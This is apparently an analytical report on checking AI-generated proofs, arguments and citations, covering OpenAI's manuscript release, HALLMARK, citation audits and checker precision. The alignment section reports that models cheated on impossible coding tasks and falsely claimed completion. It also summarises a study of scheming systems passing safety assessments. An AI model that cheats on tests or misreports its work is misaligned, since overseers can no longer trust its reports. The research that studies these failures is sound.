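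Sorani's pipeline uses a similar separation, since the agents that summarize the code don't see the written proof. With this pipeline, the share of faulty code that the three models wrongly passed fell from about 30% to 15%. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the translation check, because the code included ordinary computer algebra as well as Lean, and the researchers didn't test the separation on its own.

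### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI warns that some results without one could contain errors.

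Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalization. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people can have read much of the collection in a day.

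The release needs two kinds of review. For a formalized result, a mathematician can mainly check whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, then whether the theorem is new and worth knowing. For results that aren't formalized, someone has to check the proof itself. Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors if the author has formalized the step.

Model graders could help decide which unformalized proofs to read first, but they would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 proofs are wrong. A grader with the error rates of Sorani's three models without the pipeline would flag about 18 of the faulty proofs and 51 of the sound ones. It would miss about two faulty proofs, so someone would still need to read an unflagged proof before building on it.

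Formalization may become fast enough to avoid much of this work. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations and another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved and said the proof still needs examination. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the October release said its involvement doesn't validate the results.

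### Arguments with no answer key

A conceptual argument depends on definitions, analogies and judgements about what evidence means. The proof assistant Lean could check any deductive steps it may contain, but not whether its premises are true or its definitions capture the right idea. Conceptual arguments also usually lack a reference solution. A high score on olympiad proofs is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge them.

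Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, contains many arguments of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research themselves. They argue that it could produce a convincing but false assessment that the next AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The argument runs as follows:

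1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely observe a powerful system in the situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge what indirect tests show. They also have to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness.
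3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people do it or agents trained on human judgements.
4. These errors will be harder to find in research by AI agents.
5. Trial and error can't be relied on to correct them, because developers may deploy a dangerous system before they discover that the assessment was wrong.
6. So the plan could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe.

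Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be those that people miss. Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for. Agents also share training data and often weights, so their errors are more likely to coincide. They can produce more research than people can read carefully. Some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

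The conclusion can hold even if no single study is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate how much this can matter with made-up numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone sees the papers. A system that isn't scheming passes every paper's test, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

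Now suppose there is a probability *s* that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system passes every test. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is

$$q = s + (1-s)\left(\tfrac12\right)^n,$$

and the chance that a system with *n* passes is scheming is *q*/(1 + *q*). With *s* = 10% and ten papers, that is about 9%, more than ninety times the estimate that treats the papers as independent. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

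### How strong the argument is

The deductive part of the argument is convincing, since a false assessment is possible if important errors go undetected and nothing corrects them before deployment. But Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that this "could" happen and don't estimate how likely it is. They note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because evaluators caught those cases, the results show that agents produce misleading work but not that reviewers will miss it.

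The fourth premise is open to challenge because AI research is in some respects easier to test than human research. A developer can run the same agent thousands of times, plant faults in its work, and measure how many the reviewers find. The detection rate would replace some of the speculation about undetected errors. But testers can plant only faults they know how to describe, and the argument is mostly about errors people don't recognize.

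The fifth premise may also be too pessimistic about feedback. Researchers can try their methods on weaker systems, where mistakes do less damage, or ask agents to redo finished projects whose results appeared after the agents' training cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues recommend the second approach themselves. They accept that current methods can be tested on weaker systems, but doubt that success there will carry over to systems more capable than people. That doubt seems reasonable and is probably the hardest part of the disagreement to settle in advance.

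A third reply is that assessors can allow for shared errors without identifying them all. In the example with ten papers, an assessor who included a 10% chance of a common failure would report a 9% risk and might refuse to deploy the system. The assessment would be discouraging but not false. The assessor would still have to choose the 10%, with no answer key to check it against. But this reply does show that the danger comes from overconfidence about *s*, and that adding similar studies won't reduce that danger.

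### Checks without a formal proof

An evaluator can still check a conceptual argument systematically. For example, the Tessel-300 memo argues that the second automatic pass is safe because it will not increase the expected number of errors. We assume for now that the cited lemma exists and is true.

Numbering the premises is the place to start, including any that the author left unstated:

1. A second pass can't raise the expected number of errors if the checker is wrong on fewer than one step in ten.
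2. The team's checker is wrong on one step in twenty-five.
3. A change that doesn't raise the expected number of errors is safe.

The memo never states the third premise, but its argument depends on it unless "safe" means "adds no expected errors". Unlike the claim-to-evidence map, this list is mainly for finding assumptions that the text does not support at all.

The evaluator should then search for a counterexample to each general premise and each inference. A counterexample to the third premise would be a second pass that corrects ten misprints in a proof but introduces one false lemma. The proof then has fewer errors but no longer works. Somebody else can verify a counterexample without trusting the evaluator. It has to satisfy the conditions of the premise or inference and still make the result false. Models can reject sound work on pedantic grounds, and this requirement should filter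 out some of those objections.

Before giving a verdict, the evaluator should write the strongest objection it can find and name the premise or step the objection attacks. In the memo, the strongest objection is that the lemma makes the wrong comparison. The lemma compares a proof before and after the second pass, but the team wants that pass to replace a human reader. If the reader would have removed more errors than the pass does, the replacement leaves more errors in the proof, even when the lemma is true and the checker is as accurate as the team believes.

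Some indirect evidence supports arguing before judging. Ospanov and colleagues built a grader that first writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly scores how fair those justifications are and picks a mark. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with experts rose from 0.45 under a majority vote to 0.63. Two of the other three models also improved clearly over the best majority vote, and the third matched it. But the method needs a reference solution, so the result may not carry over to arguments that have none.

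Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test checks like these, using questions that a specialist can answer reliably but a non-specialist can't. A tester could give non-specialists a model's numbered premises and objections and see whether these bring their verdicts closer to the specialist's. The test would need matched controls, because a model told to find the strongest objection will produce one even when the argument is sound.

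An unsuccessful search for a counterexample doesn't prove that a step is valid, particularly if the evaluator tried only convenient cases such as four equal numbers. No search can settle a premise such as a 10% chance that ten papers share a false theory. For such a premise, the evaluator should report how the conclusion changes with the number (lowering it from 10% to 1% reduces the risk in the example from 9% to about 1%) and leave the choice of number to someone who can defend it.

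## Fabricated citations and why reviewers pass them

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. The Tessel-300 memo cites a 2023 paper by Brandvold and Ishikura that supposedly proves the second pass safe. No such paper exists, so correcting the reference would not help a reader find it. Several other citation faults can look the same in a reference list.

| Fault | Does the work exist? | Example | Remedy |
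|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Yes | "Smtih" for "Smith" | Correct the spelling |
| Wrong details | Yes | The right title with the wrong conference and one wrong author | Correct the entry |
| Dead link | Yes | An address that stopped working when the publisher moved the page | Replace the link |
| Miscited work | Yes | A real paper on proof length, cited for a lemma about error rates | Find a source that supports the claim, or drop the claim |
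| Fabricated citation | No | Brandvold and Ishikura (2023) | Remove the entry and reconsider every claim that depends on it |

Typing errors, wrong details and dead links leave the support for a claim intact. Miscited works and fabricated citations don't.

Wrong details and fabrication are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. An entry gives a work's title, authors, venue and year, and often an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent number for a publication). When a language model writes the entry, some of these may be real and others invented.

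### One hundred entries from NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its tool searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and employees checked the flagged entries by hand. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 of these entries, with notes on which details match a real work.

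Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 entries by their most conspicuous fault:

- 66 were invented throughout.
- 27 mixed real and invented details.
- 4 gave a real identifier that belongs to a different paper.
- 2 contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".
- 1 attached a plausible but nonexistent title to what is probably a real researcher's name.

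One of the mixed entries, from a paper on adaptive control, lists nine authors, beginning with Mario Paolone, and gives the title "A benchmark model for power system stability controls".

| Part of the entry | Real or invented? |
|---|---|
| Nine authors | Real. They published a paper together. |
| Year (2020) | Correct for that paper |
| Title | Wrong. Their paper has a different one. |
| *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* | A real journal, but not where their paper appeared |
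| Volume 35, issue 5, pages 3627–3635 | Wrong |

A reviewer who works on power systems might recognise the names and think the title and journal suit them. Ansari argues that fabricated citations pass review because such details reinforce one another. A hurried reviewer may ask whether the title suits the field, the names are familiar and the link works, and a single fabricated entry can pass all three tests. Another of the 100 entries gives an arXiv number that opens a real paper with a different title and different authors, which will reassure a reviewer who checks only that the link works.

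A fitting title, familiar names and a suitable journal are probably weak evidence that a reference is genuine, because a model that invents a reference generates all three to fit the topic. By Ansari's coding, at least 50 of the 66 wholly invented entries had a title that suited the field. Even if every genuine title does too, a suitable title reduces the odds that an entry is fabricated by only about a quarter (a factor of 50/66). Familiar names and a fitting journal probably add little more.

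Ansari's other evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. He reports that all 100 entries combined at least two kinds of fault, but he coded them alone and gave every entry a secondary category, so the 100% is partly a result of how he coded them. He also defines wholly invented entries as having no real identifier, yet describes some entries in that category as having one.

A bigger problem is that all 100 entries had passed review. Without fabricated citations that reviewers caught for comparison, the data can't show whether plausible details helped these ones pass. The two placeholder entries also passed, though anyone who read "Firstname Lastname" would have recognized it as a placeholder. A simpler explanation is that reviewers mostly don't read the reference list closely.

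Ansari also suggests that models sometimes repeat fabricated citations from their training data. His example is a fabricated citation that appears in both a NeurIPS paper and an earlier preprint. But the two papers have similar titles and both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper. The authors may have carried the citation over themselves.

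### Where to draw the line

Some of GPTZero's 100 entries don't fit the definition of a fabricated citation used here. According to the company's notes, at least seven have the title of a real paper. One cites "MuSR", a real paper on testing multistep reasoning, but leaves out two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. Another credits "DeepFM", a real paper on predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, and gives the year and conference of a paper they did write.

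GPTZero includes such entries because it thinks a person would be unlikely to make these mistakes, so its definition depends partly on how an error arose. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes the conference board's reply that the affected papers are "not necessarily invalidated". The board suggests that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. That could easily explain the MuSR entry, but it is a poor explanation for an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" whose title, DOI and web address are all invented.

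Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) count the two kinds separately in *GhostCite*. They examined papers from eight AI and security conferences and found 603 untraceable citations and 136 with wrong details. One wrong subtitle appeared in 16 papers, and they suspect it came from the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference reviews. If so, careful authors could have copied it without using a language model.

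It can be unclear whether a cited work exists. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, describe a conference paper that cited a nonexistent publication. They found a document with the same title on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper, but its figures were empty and somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A document with that title therefore exists, but it is unfinished and can't support a claim.

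Penalties depend on how a hallucinated citation is defined. NeurIPS policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical-journal editors, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports. Under GPTZero's broad definition, that rule would require retracting a paper for garbling the details of a real source. Maxim Topaz, who led a large audit of biomedical references, would retract a paper if fabricated references are central to its conclusions and correct it if one or two are incidental. The publisher PLOS says that misconduct involves intent, which a reference list can't establish.

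A language-model evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by reporting separately whether the work exists and what the argument loses without it. In the memo, the claim that the second pass is safe loses its only support. If the Brandvold and Ishikura paper were one of six cited in a background sentence, deleting the reference would change almost nothing. The nonexistent work would still be a reason to check the other references, because the author evidently hadn't read everything in the list.

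### How many get through

GPTZero's report gives the number of NeurIPS papers with fabricated citations as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Ansari uses 53, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* uses 51. Either figure is about 1% of the papers scanned. The true number is probably higher, since GPTZero says it found hundreds of fabricated citations and published only 100. The Decoder notes that the company was promoting a citation checker, though readers can look up the published entries themselves.

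Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each reference's title in two large catalogues, removed websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles still missing.

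Some genuine references always fail such a search, for instance because software misreads the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how far the share of unmatched references has risen since language models came into wide use, without labelling individual references as fabricated. In a hypothetical case where 1.1% failed the search before and 1.5% fail now, they would attribute the extra 0.4% to language models. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

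They also estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations in arXiv submissions passed moderation, which is unsurprising because arXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. Journals seem to have caught an even smaller share. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This figure may be too high if the search missed some genuine works and they were counted as hallucinated, since authors had no reason to remove those.

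In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked 97.1 million references from papers in PubMed Central. Each reference carried a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to each article in the main biomedical index. If the title in a reference differed from the title recorded under its identifier, they screened out formatting errors and then searched four databases for the cited title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

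These audits report results in different units, so the table converts them to fabricated citations per 10,000 references. For NeurIPS and the Topaz audit, the conversion assumes 39 references per paper, which is close to the average in both Xu's and Topaz's data.

| Audit | Papers | How it decides that a work doesn't exist | Per 10,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | Unmatched titles in excess of the earlier level | 39 |
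| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Unmatched titles in excess of the earlier level | 27 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | The tool finds no full match and an employee agrees | at least 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2020–2025 | No closely similar title, and a search by hand finds nothing | 3 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, late 2025 | The title doesn't match its identifier and is in none of four databases | 1.3 |

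The two audits of PubMed Central differ about twentyfold, probably mostly because Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier, so they could examine a reference to one only if it carried the identifier of some other article. Fabricated citations are probably concentrated among the excluded references, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Retraction Watch article. In their validation, Topaz and colleagues measured a precision of 91% but didn't measure what share of fabricated citations they detected.

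The method of Zhao and colleagues could instead overcount, because anything else that made genuine references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of obscure sources, would count as fabrication. They still consider their estimate a lower bound because a reference with a real title passes even if every other detail is wrong. The true rate in PubMed Central is therefore uncertain, but probably well above 1.3 in 10,000.

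The conference figures are lower than the arXiv figure partly because they cover only accepted papers and partly because people confirmed each case. Xu's figure also averages over years in which few authors used language models. Bienz and colleagues checked by hand every reference that had no exact match, going as far as the cited pages if necessary. They found 38 references with rephrased or untraceable titles in 13 of the 353 papers (3.7%) in the 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, and none in the 2021 proceedings.

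The audits agree much more closely on the trend. Zhao and Topaz both found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. In Xu's data, the share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Untraceable citations therefore predate chatbots, but they have recently become more common. Language models are the obvious explanation, although Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in indexing may have contributed.

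Newer models may already be reversing the trend. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a reference outright and failed every time, though it still got authors and DOIs wrong. Any improvement would take time to appear in the audits, because biomedical papers are typically published 100 to 200 days after submission, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Papers from early 2026 therefore mostly reflect tools that authors used in 2025.

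### Why human reviewers miss them

In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations, but at least 100 fabricated or garbled citations still appeared in accepted papers. The instruction evidently didn't lead reviewers to look references up. In a survey of 30 volunteer reviewers by Xu and colleagues, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but the answers fit what happened at NeurIPS.

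Looking up every reference is also tedious and rarely uncovers a fabrication. At the rate GPTZero reported, a reviewer would have to check about 3,500 references for every affected paper found. Few conference reviewers will do that on top of judging the experiments, especially if they assume authors have read what they cite.

Reading the argument closely doesn't help reviewers catch an invented source, because it can fit a sentence better than a real one. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference matched the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, so a reviewer would have judged it relevant. The memo's lemma likewise supplies exactly the condition that the team's checker meets. Such a convenient fit is a reason to look the source up.

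### What a model can tell without search

A model reviewer without a search tool can judge a citation only by whether it sounds familiar. A fabricated title is made of words that a language model rated as probable, so it may well sound familiar to another model with similar training. The reviewer may also wrongly flag a genuine paper published after its training cutoff, as the models tested by Kim and colleagues did with recent papers.

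Fabrication is also most common among recent citations. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. An evaluator therefore has to be most suspicious of recent references, which it is least able to recognise.

The same 13 models did badly at checking citations. Given 100 entries, half of them valid, they classified 38% correctly on average, when guessing would have scored 50%. They accepted 30% of the valid entries and caught 46% of the invalid ones. The below-chance result suggests that the entries were unusually misleading, and the invalid ones had already got past authors and reviewers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers tried to enable web search through an outside service but can't be sure it fully worked. The stronger models in Kim's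 tests did far better, so the 38% is weak evidence about current evaluators.

The text of a reference offers some clues to whether it is fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. Given one fabricated and one genuine reference, it would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from a model excluded from its training data. But Naser's references came straight from models asked for sources. In a submitted paper, the authors may already have removed the most obvious fabrications, which would make the classifier's task harder.

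Like Kim's tests, these present references in isolation, so they are only indirect evidence of how models perform in full reviews. A model instructed to assess novelty, experiments and clarity will probably catch fewer fabricated citations, for much the same reason that human reviewers miss them.

A fabricated citation might also raise an evaluator's score by making a claim look better supported. Cosmetic rewriting raised AI reviewers' ratings in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, but that experiment didn't isolate the effect of references. A tester could measure it by giving an evaluator three copies of a paper that are identical except that one important claim appears with no citation, a fabricated one, or a genuine one that supports it. If the copy with the fabricated citation scored higher than the copy with none, the evaluator would be rewarding the mere presence of a reference.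 The memo would make a good test case because, without the citation to Brandvold and Ishikura, its claim that errors can't rise has no support, and most reviewers would question it.

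## Checking that a cited work exists and supports the claim

Fabricated citations and real works that don't support the claim need separate checks. Looking up whether a work exists is easier to automate than checking whether it supports the claim. The hardest part of the lookup is deciding what to conclude when a search finds nothing.

### Looking up a reference

A program can check whether a cited work exists in five steps:

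1. Split the entry into title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI.
2. Resolve the identifier, and note whether it leads to the cited work, to a different work or to nothing.
3. Search several databases for the title. If none of them has it, search for the authors.
4. Compare the title, authors, venue and year with the closest record.
5. Return *verified* if a record matches the entry, *contradicted* if a record conflicts with it, and *uncertain* otherwise. Attach the records.

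A checker can rarely determine from an identifier alone whether a cited work exists, because many genuine papers have none. Only 46% of the genuine entries in HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, have a DOI. The checker also has to distinguish a database search that found nothing from one that failed. Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, rejected the researchers' access key throughout one of their experiments. A checker that treats such a failure as "no record found" could wrongly flag a genuine citation as fabricated.

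The comparison also needs to allow for some mismatches. Genuine entries often differ from the official record in accents, hyphens or the order of a person's names, and a paper's author list can change between preprint and publication.

One reference in the NeurIPS papers listed nine real authors but gave a wrong title. A title search finds nothing, but an author search should find the 2020 paper that the nine published together. Its title, journal and page numbers differ from those in the reference, so the evaluator can tell the citing authors which work they probably meant.

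The program marks the memo's reference to Brandvold and Ishikura as uncertain because no database has the title or the names, and the entry gives no venue or identifier to show where the paper should appear. An uncertain result therefore can't count as a pass. Somebody has to ask the memo's author for a copy, which the author won't be able to supply.

### What HALLMARK tests

Kim and colleagues released HALLMARK, a set of 2,526 bibliography entries, in July 2026 and later revised it. 1,036 of the entries are genuine, nearly all of them papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 are faulty in one of 14 ways. Some faults, such as a publication year in the future, can be found with a quick check. Others require comparing several details, such as when a real title is credited to another paper's authors. Titles that differ from a real one by a word or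 two, such as "Attention Is All You Want", are among the hardest to detect.

Each entry also carries the answers to six sub-tests:

- Does the DOI resolve?
- Does the title exist?
- Do the authors match the paper?
- Is the venue real and correct?
- Are the required fields complete?
- Do the databases agree?

These answers help explain a checker's mistakes. "Attention Is All You Want" fails only the questions about the title and the databases, so a checker that accepts it probably looked at the DOI without comparing the title.

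The researchers made most of the benchmark's faulty entries themselves, usually by altering genuine entries with a program. Only 108 come from real papers. Of the 72 faulty entries from real papers that they sorted by type, 40 cited realistic but wholly invented works. The benchmark spreads its entries roughly evenly over the types, so its detection rates give subtle alterations more weight than they seem to have in practice.

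The table shows results on the 1,119 entries of the public development set. The models without lookups answered from memory.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
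| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch almost the same share of faulty entries, but DeepSeek wrongly flags more than four times as many genuine ones, a difference that detection rates don't measure.

The false-positive rates depend heavily on the prompt. In an experiment with four models and 150 entries, changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking barely changed. Most models also did much worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. The table is therefore better evidence of which checkers raise more false alarms than of how many false alarms a conference should expect.

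### When one missing record counts as proof

Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate by 13 points and its false-positive rate by almost 7. Sonnet 4.6 started with a lower false-positive rate, but it rose more, from 12.7% when the model worked from memory to 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool. Kim and colleagues attribute the false positives to the models' tendency to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found nothing, even if another database had the paper.

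To test this explanation without a language model, the researchers searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of every entry and applied three rules to the same search results.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

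The false-positive rates also show that the databases are incomplete. At least one database lacked a match for 72.9% of the genuine entries, at least two for 20.1%, and all three for 4.9%. These shares sum to 0.98, so on average a genuine entry was missing from about one of the three. A checker that treats one missing record as proof of fabrication will therefore reject most genuine papers.

Flagging an entry only when all three databases lack its title removes most false alarms but misses any faulty entry with a real title, including those with the wrong authors or venue. The comparison step catches these by looking for a record that conflicts with the entry. Combining both tests lets the rule-based program reach a detection rate of 82.0% with about the same false-positive rate as the strictest rule.

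Another test used 341 citations that ChatGPT had generated on 42 topics and that other researchers had checked by hand. GPT-5.1 with the rule-based tool wrongly flagged 47.0% of the genuine entries in the development set but only 4.5% of those in this collection, where the genuine works are journal articles that databases cover well. The tool itself caught all 139 wholly invented works but only 3 of the 12 entries with swapped authors.

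Even absence from every database is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 2% of references are wholly invented and none of those appears in any database, while 4.9% of genuine works are also missing from all of them. The chance that a missing work is invented is then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.049} \approx 29\%.$$

Most of the missing works would still be genuine, so the procedure above returns *uncertain* for them. The judges that Shah and colleagues tested erred in the other direction by taking a gap in the record as a sign that a document was still valid.

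### A rule-based stage before the model

Kim and colleagues avoided most of the extra false alarms by running bibtex-updater first and giving a model only the entries that the program left undecided. The program settled 882 of the 1,119 entries, marking 498 valid and 384 faulty. Sonnet 4.6 examined the remaining 237, with up to five tool calls for each. It classified 151 as faulty and 2 as valid, and left 84 unresolved. With the unresolved entries counted as flagged, the system had a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

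These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers developed its first stage, bibtex-updater, alongside HALLMARK's list of error types, and some of the sub-tests mirror the program's own steps. They treat the result as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. On a held-out set of 831 entries, the detection rate was again 99.0%, but the false-positive rate rose to 5.8%. That set contains the same types of error, so it doesn't test how the system would handle a type that its developers hadn't thought of.

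The counts also suggest that the model contributed very little to the headline result. Flagging all 237 undecided entries without using a model would have changed only two verdicts, the two that Sonnet cleared. Nearly all of the undecided entries were faulty, which is unsurprising in a set where more than half of all entries are faulty. In a real reference list, far more of the undecided entries would be genuine, so the model's ability to clear them, which HALLMARK barely tests, would matter much more.

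*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) provides some evidence that a language model can help check citations. An automatic pipeline agreed with hand-checked labels on 46% of 50 citations, and adding a language-model judge raised the agreement to 96%. Since 44 of the 50 were genuine, the pipeline alone must have mislabelled at least 21 genuine citations. Accepting every citation would have scored 88%, so the sample is weak evidence of how well the system catches fabrications. In a larger validation with more fabricated entries, the system's typical mistake was still to label a real citation as fabricated.

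Checkers' rankings also depend on which errors count. In four of HALLMARK's error types, the cited work is real but some of its details are wrong. If flagging one of these counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage system. A checker that reports "the work exists, but the venue is wrong" avoids this problem because the reader can decide whether the error matters.

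### From error rates to the number of false flags

The precision formula from the first section mixes the checker's error rates with the base rate. The ratio of true flags to false ones separates them. Among *N* references with base rate *b*, a checker with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f* raises *dbN* true flags and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the first by the second cancels *N*:

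$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{d}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Precision depends on the checker's *d*/*f* and the base rate in the submissions. At any given base rate, the checker with the highest *d*/*f* therefore has the highest precision, but that precision can still be very low if the base rate is low.

Suppose a conference checks 40,000 references, roughly the number in a thousand papers, and 2% of them are faulty. That makes 800 faulty references and 39,200 sound ones. With the error rates from HALLMARK, the checkers would produce these results:

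| Checker | *d*/*f* | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage system | 26.8 | 792 | 1,450 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 381 | 1,960 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.9 | 725 | 6,037 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 2.0 | 774 | 18,738 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 729 | 27,518 | 3% |

Opus 4.7 raises about eight false flags for every true one, compared with fewer than two for the two-stage system. Gemini 2.5 Pro has better precision than Opus but misses more than half of the faulty references, so precision shouldn't be the only criterion. At the false-positive rate from its held-out test, the two-stage system would raise about 2,270 false flags instead of 1,450, and its precision would fall to 26%.

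Running the models is cheap compared with checking the entries they flag. Kim and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.7 costs about $5 per thousand entries, or $200 for the whole conference, but people then have to look into 6,762 flags.

The 2% rate is an assumption, and most of the audits described earlier found fewer fabricated citations. It may not be too high for HALLMARK's broader category, which includes real works with wrong details. But at the 0.39% rate of fabricated citations that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, only 156 of the 40,000 references would be fabricated. The two-stage system would catch about 154 of them and raise 1,474 false flags, a precision of 9%.

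The biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues found a far lower rate, about 0.004%. At that rate, 40,000 references would contain one or two fabrications on average. The two-stage system would raise about 1,480 false flags and Opus 4.7 about 6,160, so almost every flag would be wrong. The audit probably missed many fabrications, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, only about 1% of the two-stage system's flags would be right.

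Even a checker that catches every fault needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate for half of its flags to be right. That rate is about 2% in the first example and 0.004% in the last, where it amounts to one false alarm per 25,000 sound references. No checker in HALLMARK comes close to 0.004%. At these base rates, a flag is a reason to look the reference up, but it is far too weak to justify accusing the author of fabrication.

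### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a citation checker and a benchmark for comparing it with others. The checker uses five agents. The first extracts the references from a PDF, and the second compares each one with references the system has already verified. If there is no close match, the third searches the web and the fourth judges whether the results agree with the reference. If the reference is still unresolved, the fifth consults scholarly sources such as Google Scholar, and the fourth judges again.

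The system saves searches by first checking its memory of verified entries. It accepts a new entry without a lookup if the entry's numerical representation is similar enough to that of a verified one, so an entry with one altered word in the title might pass.

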